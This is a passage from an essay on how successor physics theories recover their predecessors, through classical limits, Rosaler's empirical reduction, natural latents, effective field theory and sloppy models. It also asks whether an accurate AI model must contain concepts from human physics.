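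The philosopher Gordon Belot replied to Batterman in 2005 that one can define the mathematics of ray optics within that of wave optics. He imagined a pure mathematician who studies the wave equation at short wavelengths and finds the caustics there. Batterman called this mathematician "mythical" because choosing the right conditions at the surface of the drop takes physical understanding, which he thinks comes from the older theory. *Is the classical limit “singular”?* (Steeger and Feintzeig, 2021) describes this exchange.

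Belot has the stronger argument about containment. The rainbow problem needs only a sphere of water and an incoming wave, and in 1908 Gustav Mie solved Maxwell's equations for a sphere without using rays. If Belot is right, Post's principle holds almost entirely for optics, because the wave theory contains the mathematics of the ray theory at short wavelengths. Batterman can still object that Mie's long sums give the brightness of a rainbow without making clear why the pattern is so common.

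### Large quantum numbers and a small Planck's constant

Textbooks describe two ways to get classical mechanics from quantum mechanics. One is to make the quantum number, which labels the energy levels, very large. The other is to let Planck's constant $h$, which sets the size of the steps between levels, go to zero. Liboff (1984) pointed out in *The correspondence principle revisited* that these are different limits, and one of his counterexamples was the rigid rotator.

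A molecule made of two atoms a fixed distance apart is nearly a rigid rotator. If $I$ is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning, its possible energies are

$$E_l = \frac{h^2}{8\pi^2 I}\,l(l+1), \qquad l = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

When it drops from level $l$ to the one below, it gives off light of frequency

$$\nu = \frac{E_l - E_{l-1}}{h} = \frac{h}{4\pi^2 I}\,l$$

The spectral lines are therefore equally spaced, with a gap of $h/(4\pi^2 I)$. Carbon monoxide, for example, has lines near 115, 231 and 346 gigahertz. A classical rotator can turn at any rate, so its frequencies form a continuous range. Letting $h$ go to zero closes the gap, but making $l$ larger doesn't, because the gap doesn't depend on $l$.

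At large quantum numbers, the frequency of each line does approach the rate at which a classical rotator with the same energy would turn. The ratio of the two is $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$, which is 0.71 for $l = 1$ and 0.995 for $l = 100$. The energy steps also become a negligible fraction of the total energy, and *Stationary states for a particle in a box with slanted walls* (2026) treats this as the sense in which other systems with persistent gaps still obey Bohr's principle.

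Liboff's other counterexample was a particle bouncing in a box. *Exact classical limit of the quantum bouncer* (2022) gives the frequency for a drop of one level as $h(2n-1)/(8md^2)$, where $n$ is the quantum number, $m$ the particle's mass and $d$ the width of the box. This frequency goes to zero if only $h$ goes to zero, and to infinity if only $n$ grows. Getting the classical frequency, $v/2d$ for a particle of speed $v$, requires taking both limits together while holding $nh$ constant, which keeps the particle's momentum fixed. *The high energy limit of the trajectory representation of quantum mechanics* objects that a box with perfectly hard walls inherently breaks Bohr's principle, because the particle's wavelength changes infinitely abruptly at the wall. This objection does not apply to the rotator, which has no walls.

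Planck's constant never changes in the real world. A bicycle wheel differs from a molecule because its moment of inertia is so large that neighbouring frequencies are only about $10^{-34}$ hertz apart. Telling two of them apart would take roughly $10^{16}$ times the age of the universe. Bohr disliked talk of $h$ going to zero, and in an anecdote in *Between classical and quantum*, he answered it by writing $e^2/hc$ on a blackboard. This ratio, which measures the strength of electric forces in atoms, becomes infinite as $h$ goes to zero.

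### What else a classical path requires

Even a tiny Planck's constant does not guarantee that a particle follows a classical path. In quantum mechanics, the spread in a particle's position multiplied by the spread in its momentum is at least $\hbar/2$, where $\hbar = h/2\pi$. *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018) points out that the spreads can be arbitrarily large whatever the value of $\hbar$, so one must also assume that both are small. Similarly, to get the Galilean transformation from relativity, one must assume a condition on distances as well as low speed.

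Physicists do not agree on a standard procedure for taking the classical limit. *What is Physics For?* (2026) argues that no method works for every quantum theory, and that some quantum models have no well-defined classical limit. *Classical mechanics as the high-entropy limit of quantum mechanics* (2024) proposes a different method, which makes the state of the system more and more uncertain until the quantum features no longer matter.

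For chaotic systems, it matters whether one takes $\hbar$ to zero or time to infinity first. Chaos, strictly defined, concerns what happens over infinite time. Batterman explains that for any fixed time, one can make $\hbar$ small enough for a classical picture to guide the construction of the quantum wave. But if time goes to infinity first, the classical motion develops folds finer than $\hbar$ and the construction breaks down.

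The conflict can affect predictions even for real systems, where time is finite and $\hbar$ is not zero. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically. Berry cites an unpublished calculation by Ronald Fox that quantum effects would suppress the chaos within a few decades if Hyperion were completely isolated. But sunlight keeps striking it, and Berry estimates that a single photon destroys the quantum relationships responsible for the suppression in about $10^{-50}$ seconds. He regards this process, called decoherence, as an elaborate version of averaging away the stripes on the wall. Any condition for recovering classical mechanics from quantum mechanics for Hyperion must therefore include its surroundings as well as its size.

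### Two low-speed limits of electromagnetism

In 1973, Michel Le Bellac and Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond found that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism has two different low-speed limits. If an observer moves slowly at velocity $\mathbf{v}$ through an electric field $\mathbf{E}$ and a magnetic field $\mathbf{B}$, one might expect the observer to measure

$$\mathbf{E}' = \mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{B}, \qquad \mathbf{B}' = \mathbf{B} - \frac{1}{c^2}\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{E}$$

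These are the relativistic formulas with $\gamma$ set to 1. But they are inconsistent with Galilean relativity, as de Montigny and Rousseaux point out in *On the electrodynamics of moving bodies at low velocities*. Applying them for a velocity $\mathbf{v}$ and then for a velocity $\mathbf{w}$ should give the same result as applying them once for $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{w}$, but it leaves an extra term, $-\mathbf{w}\times(\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{E})/c^2$. One of the two corrections must be dropped, and which one depends on the relative strength of the fields.

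| | Electric limit | Magnetic limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | $E$ much larger than $cB$ | $E$ much smaller than $cB$ |
| Field that changes for a moving observer | Magnetic | Electric |
| Effect left out | A changing magnetic field produces an electric field | A changing electric field produces a magnetic field |
| Example of use | Fluids that carry electric charge | Fluids that carry electric current |

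Moving at 10 metres per second through the 1-tesla field of a strong magnet produces an electric field of 10 volts per metre. Electric generators depend on this effect, which the electric limit omits. Neither limit contains light, because light requires changing electric and magnetic fields to produce each other.

In *Non-relativistic limits of Maxwell's equations*, Manfredi (2013) derives both the electric and magnetic limits from the full theory using two small quantities. The first is the typical speed divided by the speed of light, and the second is small when positive and negative charges almost cancel, as in a copper wire. The electric limit results when only the first is small, and the magnetic limit when both are small and comparable in size. *Aspects of Non-Relativistic Quantum Field Theories* (2023) gives a simpler explanation using the constants $\varepsilon_0$ and $\mu_0$, which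 set the strengths of electric and magnetic effects. Since $\varepsilon_0\mu_0c^2 = 1$, at least one of them must go to zero as $c$ goes to infinity.

Chen and colleagues accept only the electric limit as consistent with the Galilean transformation. They object that in the magnetic limit a moving observer finds a small extra electric charge on a wire carrying current, which doesn't follow from the Galilean rules for space and time. Manfredi's derivation does produce the extra charge, as a correction of second order in the small quantities. In any case, engineers use the magnetic equations successfully, and Post's principle is about successful results.

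The principle holds in this example. Maxwell's theory has to reproduce the older laws of charges and of currents, each where experiments had confirmed it, and it does. But the theory has more than one low-speed limit, so someone who knew only Maxwell's equations, and that people had once studied slow-moving apparatus, could not work out which older theory they had used.

### Cartwright's patchwork

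Nancy Cartwright doubts that a successor theory has to cover the phenomena its predecessor explained. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that the laws of physics hold where scientists can build models that fit, mostly in carefully arranged conditions, and that we have no good reason to assume they hold everywhere. Her best-known example, borrowed from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote blown around a city square by the wind. Nobody has a mechanical model that predicts where it will land, and she does not accept that Newton's laws must govern its path anyway. On this view, Post's principle does not apply to the step from classical to quantum mechanics, because the two theories cover separate phenomena.

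Cartwright is right that success with atoms does not by itself show that quantum mechanics works for baseballs. But her view faces a difficulty because both theories can apply to the same object. An alpha particle escapes from a radioactive nucleus by a quantum process that classical mechanics forbids, yet classical mechanics accurately predicts its later path through a magnetic field. If the two theories had separate domains, a single particle would have to cross from one to the other during its flight.

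### Approximation without a limiting world

Another way to answer Berry and Batterman is to ask why the limit itself matters. In 2012, the philosopher John Norton distinguished approximation, an inexact description of a real system, from idealization, which replaces the real system with an imaginary one. An approximation found by taking a limit can give a different value from the idealization. As a ball of radius 1 stretches into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches $3\pi/4$, about 2.36. An infinitely long cylinder of the same radius looks like the end point of the stretching, but its ratio is 2.

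The same applies to the flashlights. "The average brightness is within 1.6 per cent of 2" is an approximation about real light, and it is true whether or not light of zero wavelength makes sense. With Norton's distinction, we can keep the part of Post's principle that concerns tested results, but we give up the stronger idea that the old theory exactly describes some extreme case of the new one.

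Samuel Fletcher found that, for gravity, whether a limit exists can depend on which measurable quantities have to agree. The same is true of the flashlights. Wave optics has a ray limit if only the average brightness must agree, but not if the brightness must agree at every point. This preserves Post's principle as long as past measurements determine which quantities count. If a theorist could choose them afterwards, almost any new theory could satisfy the principle.

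Jeremy Butterfield has argued for something stronger, that taking a limit often lets one define the old theory using only the terms of the new one. Steeger and Feintzeig try to show this for quantum mechanics. The singular behaviour that worries Batterman appears in wavefunctions of the form $ae^{iS/\hbar}$, which oscillate infinitely fast as $\hbar$ goes to zero. They look instead at measurable quantities and the rules for multiplying them. In quantum mechanics the order of multiplication matters, and for position $Q$ and momentum $P$

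$$QP - PQ = i\hbar$$

As $\hbar$ shrinks, the order in which quantities are multiplied matters less, and in the limit they multiply like ordinary numbers, as they do in classical mechanics. Earlier versions of this limit assumed the classical theory from the start. Steeger and Feintzeig start with quantum theories only for values of $\hbar$ above zero, and show that under suitable conditions exactly one set of quantities, the classical one, fits on smoothly at zero. They interpret a change in $\hbar$ as a change of units, since the same constant has a smaller numerical value in larger units.

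This would save more of Post's principle than Norton does, because mathematical structure carries over as well as numbers. But the result mainly covers the framework of classical quantities. Steeger and Feintzeig have only preliminary results about motion, and they leave aside the chaotic systems that interest Batterman most. Their result also depends on how quantities scale as $\hbar$ changes, and a quantum theory with one fixed value of $\hbar$ doesn't contain that information.

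*Reductive explanation and the construction of quantum theories* treats the requirement as advice, much as Post did. It proposes that physicists building a quantum theory should choose its possible states so that the theory can explain why its classical counterpart succeeded.

### Reduction one system at a time

In *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation*, Rosaler defines reduction without relying on limits. On his account, an old theory reduces to a new one if the new theory can model, at least as accurately, every real system that the old one models well. Taking a limit may help show this, but it can produce nonsense. Setting $\hbar$ to zero in Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives $0 = \hat{H}\psi$, which is not a law of classical mechanics.

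A limit can also exist without showing that one theory reduces to another. Rosaler imagines a world in which Newton's laws are exactly true. Relativity would still approach Newtonian mechanics at low speed, because the limit follows from the equations, but it would be the less accurate theory. Whether one theory reduces to another therefore depends partly on experiments.

His method compares two models of the same system. For the alpha particle in a magnetic field, it goes roughly as follows:

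1. The classical model gives a definite position and momentum at each moment, and experiments show how accurately it tracks the particle, and for how long. Call the largest error $\delta$.
2. The quantum model gives a wave. Decoherence from the surroundings keeps the wave narrow.
3. A "bridge function" turns the quantum state into something comparable with the classical one. Here it takes the average position and momentum.
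4. A theorem by Paul Ehrenfest implies that for a narrow wave, these averages nearly obey Newton's equations.
5. The bridged quantum path must stay within $2\delta$ of the classical path for as long as the classical model works, because each can differ from the particle's real path by at most $\delta$.

If experiments showed that the classical model remains accurate after the quantum averages have diverged from it, the reduction would fail, even though the mathematics would be the same.

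*'Formal' vs. 'Empirical' Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015) applies this approach to the argument from singular limits. Batterman compares the quantum wave to $\cos(2\pi x/\lambda)$, which has no limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, but he does not say which property of a real system $\hbar$ should be small compared with. Without that, it is hard to tell what the missing limit implies about a real particle.

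Gutschmidt points out that physicists can use Newton's theory to explain many gravitational phenomena for which nobody has found a solution of Einstein's equations. In his view, a limit compares two independent theories without showing that one contains the other. By Rosaler's test, general relativity has reproduced Newton's successes only for the systems that someone has modelled with it, though the reduction can be partial and grow case by case.

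Rosaler's account keeps Post's demand that a successor match its predecessor's successes, and it works whether the limit is regular, singular or missing. It does not require the old laws to appear in the new theory, so it preserves less of the continuity that Post saw in the history of physics. A neural network trained on planetary orbits could meet the standard without containing any of Newton's equations. The bridge function would be a formula that turns the network's internal numbers into a planet's position and velocity. Researchers use linear probes to look for such formulas. Whether a network passes depends heavily on how complicated the formula may be. A network that stored only a planet's starting position and velocity and the elapsed time would pass if the formula could be complicated enough to solve Newton's equations.

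## The case that an accurate AI model must contain human physics

Some AI researchers have argued that any sufficiently accurate model must contain something that corresponds to the concepts of older, successful theories, which is more continuity than Rosaler's account requires. Their slogan, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named Egan's Law, is "It all adds up to normality", a line from Greg Egan's 1992 novel *Quarantine*. For example, apples kept falling after physicists discovered quantum mechanics, so quantum mechanics has to predict that apples fall.

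Egan's Law adds little to Post's principle as a rule about predictions. It would hold even if the laws of nature changed tomorrow, because a complete theory would still have to account for the old laws having worked until then. But a model can predict falling apples without containing anything that corresponds to an apple or a force.

In 2020 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), tried to turn the slogan into a theorem by asking which patterns in data force every good model to have a particular internal structure. In one of his results, two analysts each know some long-run averages, such as a company's average daily sales of red and green widgets, and each adopts the most spread-out probability distribution that fits them. If the second analyst's model predicts better than the first's, then either it already gives the first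 analyst's averages or adding them would improve it further. Wentworth admitted that this is close to trivial, since it concerns only what the models predict.

Another of Wentworth's results does concern the internal structure of theories. If physicists measure the gravitational constant with two different sets of experiments, the two values should agree. Wentworth argued that whatever a future theory uses to explain the connection between the two sets must therefore determine the constant's value.

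### Two agents with the same predictions

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) developed this idea into a general theorem. They start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's famous problem that two theories can make all the same predictions but have completely different contents. They point out that in practice, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks develop similar internal structure. This evidence is weaker for physics than for everyday concepts, because most of those networks learned from text and pictures made by people, but the theorem applies whatever the training data.

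Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They assign the same probabilities to every combination of observations, but they explain the observations with different latent variables, which are quantities in their models that they don't observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent, whatever it is, determines hers.

The theorem uses two conditions. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for all the dependence between the two parts, so that for someone who knows $\Lambda$, seeing one part gives no further help in predicting the other:

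$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if one can work it out from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that does both is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact molecular states of two separate regions. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one, and once you know the temperature, learning $X_1$ gives you practically no more information about $X_2$.

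Now suppose that Alice's latent is the temperature and that Bob uses some unfamiliar latent that also satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must also determine the temperature. The two regions are independent given Bob's latent, so if it left open whether the gas was hot or cold, there would be some chance of finding the left region hot and the right one cold. But the two regions always have the same temperature. More generally, Bob's latent must contain all the information the two regions share, including the temperature.

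This shows that the natural latent conditions are sufficient for Alice's guarantee. They are also necessary. Suppose Bob uses the complete state of the left region as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows everything about the left region can't learn more about the right region by looking at the left one again. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of the left region alone. Bob could equally have used the right region, so either region alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Without this assumption, she could choose a constant, such as the number 7, which every model trivially determines.

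### How much error the theorem allows

Real quantities rarely meet the conditions exactly. The theorem allows for this by measuring each failure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If Bob's latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and Alice's misses redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ for each of the two parts, then the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most

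$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result satisfies redundancy only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may give more heads in one batch and more tails in the other. This matters only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers 6 per cent of the range. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

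The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits. Carol can read the first batch's majority exactly from that batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The majority result is not a natural latent, because it doesn't explain everything the two batches have in common. Two batches with 900 heads each resemble each other far more than they resemble a batch with 510. The theorem still applies, since it requires mediation only from the bias and redundancy only from the majority. In physics, we can therefore show that a machine's model determines some human quantity if that quantity is redundant and the machine's latent explains all the dependence, even if the human theory is incomplete.

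### A planetary orbit

Suppose a planet moves around the Sun in a known plane, always anticlockwise, and the strength of the Sun's pull is fixed. Newton's theory needs four numbers to predict the planet's whole path, two for its starting position and two for its starting velocity. Let $X_1$ be a record of exact, dated positions during one January and $X_2$ a record for the following July. Either record is enough to calculate all four numbers, so the numbers satisfy redundancy. They also satisfy mediation, because anyone who knows them can already calculate both records. The four numbers therefore form a natural latent.

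Kepler's description also uses four numbers, but different ones: the length of the ellipse, how elongated it is, which way its long axis points, and where on it the planet starts. Take a planet that starts at the Earth's distance from the Sun, due east of it, moving north at 32.8 kilometres per second. That is 10 per cent faster than it would need for a circular orbit. If $r$ is the starting distance, $v$ the starting speed and $GM$ the strength of the Sun's pull, half the length of the ellipse, $a$, follows from

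$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2}{r} - \frac{v^2}{GM}$$

which gives 1.27 times the Earth's distance. The eccentricity is $rv^2/GM - 1$, or 0.21, for a planet that starts at its closest point to the Sun, as this one does. The long axis points east. One can also do the calculation in reverse and recover the starting position and velocity from Kepler's numbers.

If an AI predicts the same January and July records using a latent that explains their whole connection, that latent must determine these four numbers, even if the AI's makers gave it no physics. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latent represents them as physical concepts. A latent made of Ptolemy's circles on circles would qualify, because their sizes and speeds determine the orbit. So would a copy of the January record or an encrypted version of Newton's four numbers. Of the five ways to contain an old theory, the theorem establishes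 only determination. It does not show that a simple formula can recover the velocity from a network or that the network uses velocity when it extrapolates.

The guarantee doesn't cover the law of gravitation either. In the example, the same Sun pulls every planet by the same rule, and a quantity that never varies carries no information, so any latent determines it trivially. The law governs how the four numbers lead to later positions, and the theorem adds nothing about this beyond the assumption that the predictions agree. If the data covered many stars of different masses, the strength of the star's pull would become a fifth number in the natural latent, because it could be inferred from either record. The inverse-square law would enter the latent in the same way only if the data came from worlds where gravity weakens with distance at different rates.

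The prediction task also affects what the network must represent. If $X_2$ is only the planet's next position, as in the training that Vafa and colleagues used, then the past and $X_2$ share only two numbers, the coordinates of that position. A network could predict them perfectly from an internal state that didn't determine the velocity. The state would have to determine all four numbers only if the network also used it to predict a longer stretch of the future.

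Wentworth and Lorell suggest why a machine might go beyond the guarantee. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, because every other latent that does so determines it. A system that must pass its information about the past through a narrow channel should therefore tend to send the natural latent. If a network could pass only four numbers from January to July, they would have to be some re-encoding of the orbit, and a copy of the January record would not fit. But a large network usually has far more capacity, and even a network limited to four numbers might encode the orbit in a form that no physicist would recognise.

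The theorem may also help researchers look for human quantities inside a network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a die of unknown bias. If some internal numbers explain the whole connection between two sets of rolls, and can be estimated from either set alone, then those numbers must encode the bias. Researchers could test a network's internal numbers for an orbit in the same way, without assuming in advance that the network uses velocity.

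### Agreement on predictions

A machine that outperforms human physicists must make some predictions that differ from theirs. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by requiring agreement only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the predictions can differ for black holes and still agree for Mars. But even for Mars, a better theory's predictions will be slightly different, and slight differences can make the theorem fail.

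Wentworth and Lorell gave an earlier example of this in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the message is very nearly a natural latent, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, an empty latent works just as well, because he thinks there is no correlation to explain. Their latents differ by a million bits, but their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Evidence as strong as 50 correctly predicted coin tosses would therefore convert one of them to the other's view.

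This rules out a general theorem on which a small divergence between predictions implies similar latents. The problem may lie more with the measure than with physics. If astronomers measure how far Mercury's orbit turns in a century with an error of about one arcsecond, the divergence between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is more than 1,300 bits, because Newton's is 43 arcseconds lower. Yet Newtonians and relativists describe the orbit with almost the same ellipse. Since the divergence can be large even when the concepts are nearly the same, as well as small when they are unrelated, a better theorem would probably need a different measure of agreement. Wentworth and Lorell considered using one, but they were reluctant to give up the divergence because it fits well with the mathematics of information and heat.

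They also found a partial fix. For any set of data, one can construct a latent by redrawing each part at random from its probability distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's constructed latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the data. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for such latents. They call the bound mediocre because it loosens as the number of variables grows.

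Another version of the theorem, which is more robust to disagreement, concerns Solomonoff inductors. These are idealised learners that consider every computer program that could have produced their data and favour the shorter ones. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* introduces them through a customer and a bartender who agree on which drinks count as "one of those" even though neither has a name for the drink. No real computer can run a Solomonoff inductor, so it is unclear how much this version implies about a trained network.

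### Noise in the measurements

The orbit example assumed perfect measurements. When measurements are noisy, exact natural latents usually disappear. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) illustrates this with a random bit and a copy of it. If the copy is perfect, the bit is a natural latent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fresh random bit replaces the copy, the two still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but they share nothing that an observer could work out with certainty from either one alone.

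*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how close one can get when the measurements follow bell curves. Any latent that fully explains the connection between two noisy views contains information that one view alone does not reveal. This missing information grows towards half a bit as the views become more alike, and drops to zero only when they become identical. Similarly, if Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times, Bob's rolls double Alice's data about the bias, which gives her half a bit more information about it, however many rolls she already has.

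Half a bit matters little, because it corresponds to shrinking the error bar on the bias by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which affects only the last digit of the estimate. For the orbit, if the January and July records were equally informative, the remainder would be half a bit for each of the four numbers, or two bits altogether. Records that fixed each number to one part in a million would supply about 80 bits. The numbers can also be rounded until both records nearly always give the same answer. The rounded orbit no longer explains everything the records share, but it doesn't have to, because only the machine's latent needs to satisfy mediation. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* warns that the real universe is not even approximately made of bell curves, so the exact figures may not carry over.

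### Who divides the data

The theorem also assumes that both agents divide the data into the same $X_1$ and $X_2$. Different divisions can produce different natural latents. Suppose small random pushes gradually change a comet's position along its orbit but hardly affect the ellipse. Two records a month apart share all four numbers, but after ten thousand years the pushes have made the position unpredictable, so records that far apart share only the three numbers that describe the ellipse. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which the natural latent between a system's distant past and its present consists of whatever the system conserves. Energy and momentum are therefore good candidates for quantities that any machine would find, provided its data include moments far enough apart.

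A related theory by Sam Eisenstat handles data with many parts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk whose clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook's label lists the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook whose label lists any of them, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Facts that bear on two questions should go in a notebook labelled with both, because separate copies would make the clerk fetch the same facts twice whenever a visitor asked both questions. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the notebooks must have roughly equivalent contents.

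In astronomy, the questions might be where each planet of some star was on each night. An efficient library would have one notebook for the star's mass, which is relevant to every question, one for each planet's orbit, and a separate note of each night's measurement error. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, with only one shared notebook.

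Eisenstat's theorem comes closer to establishing shared concepts than the natural latent theorem does, because it excludes wasteful latents. A network that kept a full copy of January's noisy record would have to retrieve all of January's measurement errors to answer a question about July. But the theorem applies only to efficiently organised models, and training usually rewards accurate predictions regardless of how efficiently the network stores what it knows. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the hope of showing that agents who agree about the readings of scientific instruments will also share many abstract concepts "under some further assumptions", one of which is efficient organisation.

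### Latents that explain everything

The remaining assumption is that the machine's latent accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. If a network predicts July from January as well as possible, the complete set of internal numbers that its prediction depends on meets this condition, because everything useful about January must pass through them. A smaller set may not meet it, since a network might store the size of the orbit in one place and its orientation in another. The theorem then doesn't apply to either place alone, and a researcher who examined only one could wrongly conclude that the network lacked part of the orbit.

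The condition also includes things that physicists would want to leave out. If both records came from the same telescope, and its lens magnified everything by 1 per cent too much, the records would share that error. The machine's latent would then have to determine the magnification as well as the orbit, and the theorem does not distinguish properties of the planet from properties of the telescope.

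### Effective field theory

Physicists have another reason to expect old theories to survive, based on the laws themselves and not just the information in the data. Processes at very high energies or very short distances usually have little effect at lower energies and larger distances. Physicists call this decoupling. An effective field theory uses it by describing only the low-energy particles and fields and representing everything else with a few constants and small corrections.

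Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive decay became an effective theory in this way. Fermi treated the weak nuclear force as acting at a single point. In the modern theory, a heavy particle called the W boson carries the force, and the strength of the process is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{M^2 - E^2} = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(1 + \frac{E^2}{M^2} + \dots\right)$$

where $M$ is the W boson's mass and $E$ is the energy that it transfers, both in the same units. At low energy only the constant $1/M^2$ matters, and it plays the part of the constant that physicists using Fermi's approach had to measure. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the first correction is less than two parts in a million. The series works much like the one that gives Newton's kinetic energy, with $E/M$ in place of $v/c$.

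Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that this is typical. For a broad class of quantum field theories, heavy particles affect low-energy experiments only by changing the values of constants that physicists measure anyway, and by adding corrections that shrink as a power of $E/M$. The same approach works for gravity, even though nobody knows the deeper theory. Physicists have used it to calculate the leading quantum correction to Newton's gravitational potential, which is about one part in $10^{70}$ for two small objects a metre apart. If a machine discovered the correct theory of quantum gravity, the theory's low-energy predictions would almost certainly have Newton's law as their first term.

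The decoupling theorem can fail for particles, such as the top quark, that are heavy because they interact strongly with the Higgs field. The top quark's effect on the ratio of the W and Z bosons' masses grows with the quark's mass, and physicists used this to estimate that mass before they found the quark in 1995. The theorem also assumes that the deeper theory is a quantum field theory. The tiny energy of empty space is a reason for caution about this assumption, because standard estimates of high-energy physics' contribution to it are far too large.

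An effective theory can also be written in more than one form. Physicists can replace its fields with new combinations of them, which changes the equations but not the predictions for any collision. At low energies they can describe the inside of an atomic nucleus with protons, neutrons and pions, although the deeper theory is about quarks and gluons. A machine could therefore have an equivalent low-energy theory with unfamiliar variables. Decoupling is a relation between theories that someone has written down, so it doesn't imply that a network trained on low-energy data has derived its predictions from a deeper theory, or that it has any equations.

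### Carroll's argument about everyday physics

The physicist Sean Carroll has used effective field theory to argue that we know all the laws behind everyday phenomena. He means the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity for weak gravity, a combination that Frank Wilczek named the Core Theory. It covers the particles in our bodies and surroundings and the forces between them, but not dark matter, the Big Bang or the centres of black holes.

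Carroll argues that any undiscovered particle that mattered in daily life would already have shown up in experiments. In quantum field theory, if a new particle can bounce off an electron, then a collision between an electron and its antiparticle can create the new particle. The calculation for one process fixes the rate of the other. Physicists have run such collisions for decades, so any particle they have missed must be too heavy to make, too short-lived to matter or too weakly interacting to affect ordinary matter. A new long-range force would have disturbed sensitive measurements of gravity, like those that ruled out the "fifth force". Carroll concludes that future theories may replace the Core Theory as a fundamental account but must match its predictions for everyday things such as tables and brains.

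The argument depends on quantum field theory being the right framework for everyday conditions, as Carroll acknowledges. The theory has passed a huge range of tests, but if it failed in some complicated system, the failure need not involve a new particle. Nancy Cartwright would object that success in a shielded experiment is poor evidence about her example of a banknote blowing in the wind, and her doubt is hard to refute directly. Still, experiments have found the same particles and forces inside materials of every kind, and there is no known case where combining ordinary particles changes the laws they obey.

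Even if Carroll is right, his conclusion applies to a fundamental theory, not to every accurate model. A model that used only the positions, speeds and spins of billiard balls could predict their paths extremely well without containing any of the Standard Model. An AI trained on billiards would have to match the Core Theory's predictions of where the balls go, but, like a human player, it could do this without modeling quarks.

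### Sloppy models

It is still puzzling that a handful of numbers is enough for the billiard ball when it contains so many atoms. Benjamin Machta, Ricky Chachra, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna proposed a general explanation in 2013. They studied how much a model's predictions change when one adjusts its parameters. For predictions $y_k$ with measurement errors $\sigma_k$, and parameters $\theta_i$, the sensitivity is a table of numbers called the Fisher information matrix:

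$$g_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \theta_j}$$

One can calculate from this matrix which combinations of parameters affect the predictions most. In many models a few "stiff" combinations have a large effect, while the rest are "sloppy", meaning that they can change enormously with no visible effect. The sensitivities often range over many powers of ten.

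One of their examples is a crowd of particles hopping at random along a line, with a separate probability for each length of hop. After one hop, the particles' positions reveal every probability. After many hops, the crowd forms a bell curve whatever those probabilities were, and any lopsidedness shrinks as one over the square root of the number of hops, so after 100 hops it is a tenth of what it was after one. The curve depends only on the number of particles, their average drift and how fast they spread. These are the three numbers in the diffusion equation, which scientists knew long before they understood molecules.

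This also suggests why limiting cases exist. Setting a sloppy combination of parameters to an extreme value, such as zero or infinity, gives a simpler model that predicts almost equally well. Relativity contains the parameter $1/c^2$, and Newtonian mechanics is the limit where it is zero. Setting it to zero changes the kinetic energy of a cannonball at 300 metres per second by less than one part in a trillion, so the parameter is sloppy for cannonballs. It is stiff for a particle accelerator. An AI trained on cannonballs would have to get the mass and speed right but could have almost any small value of $1/c^2$, including zero.

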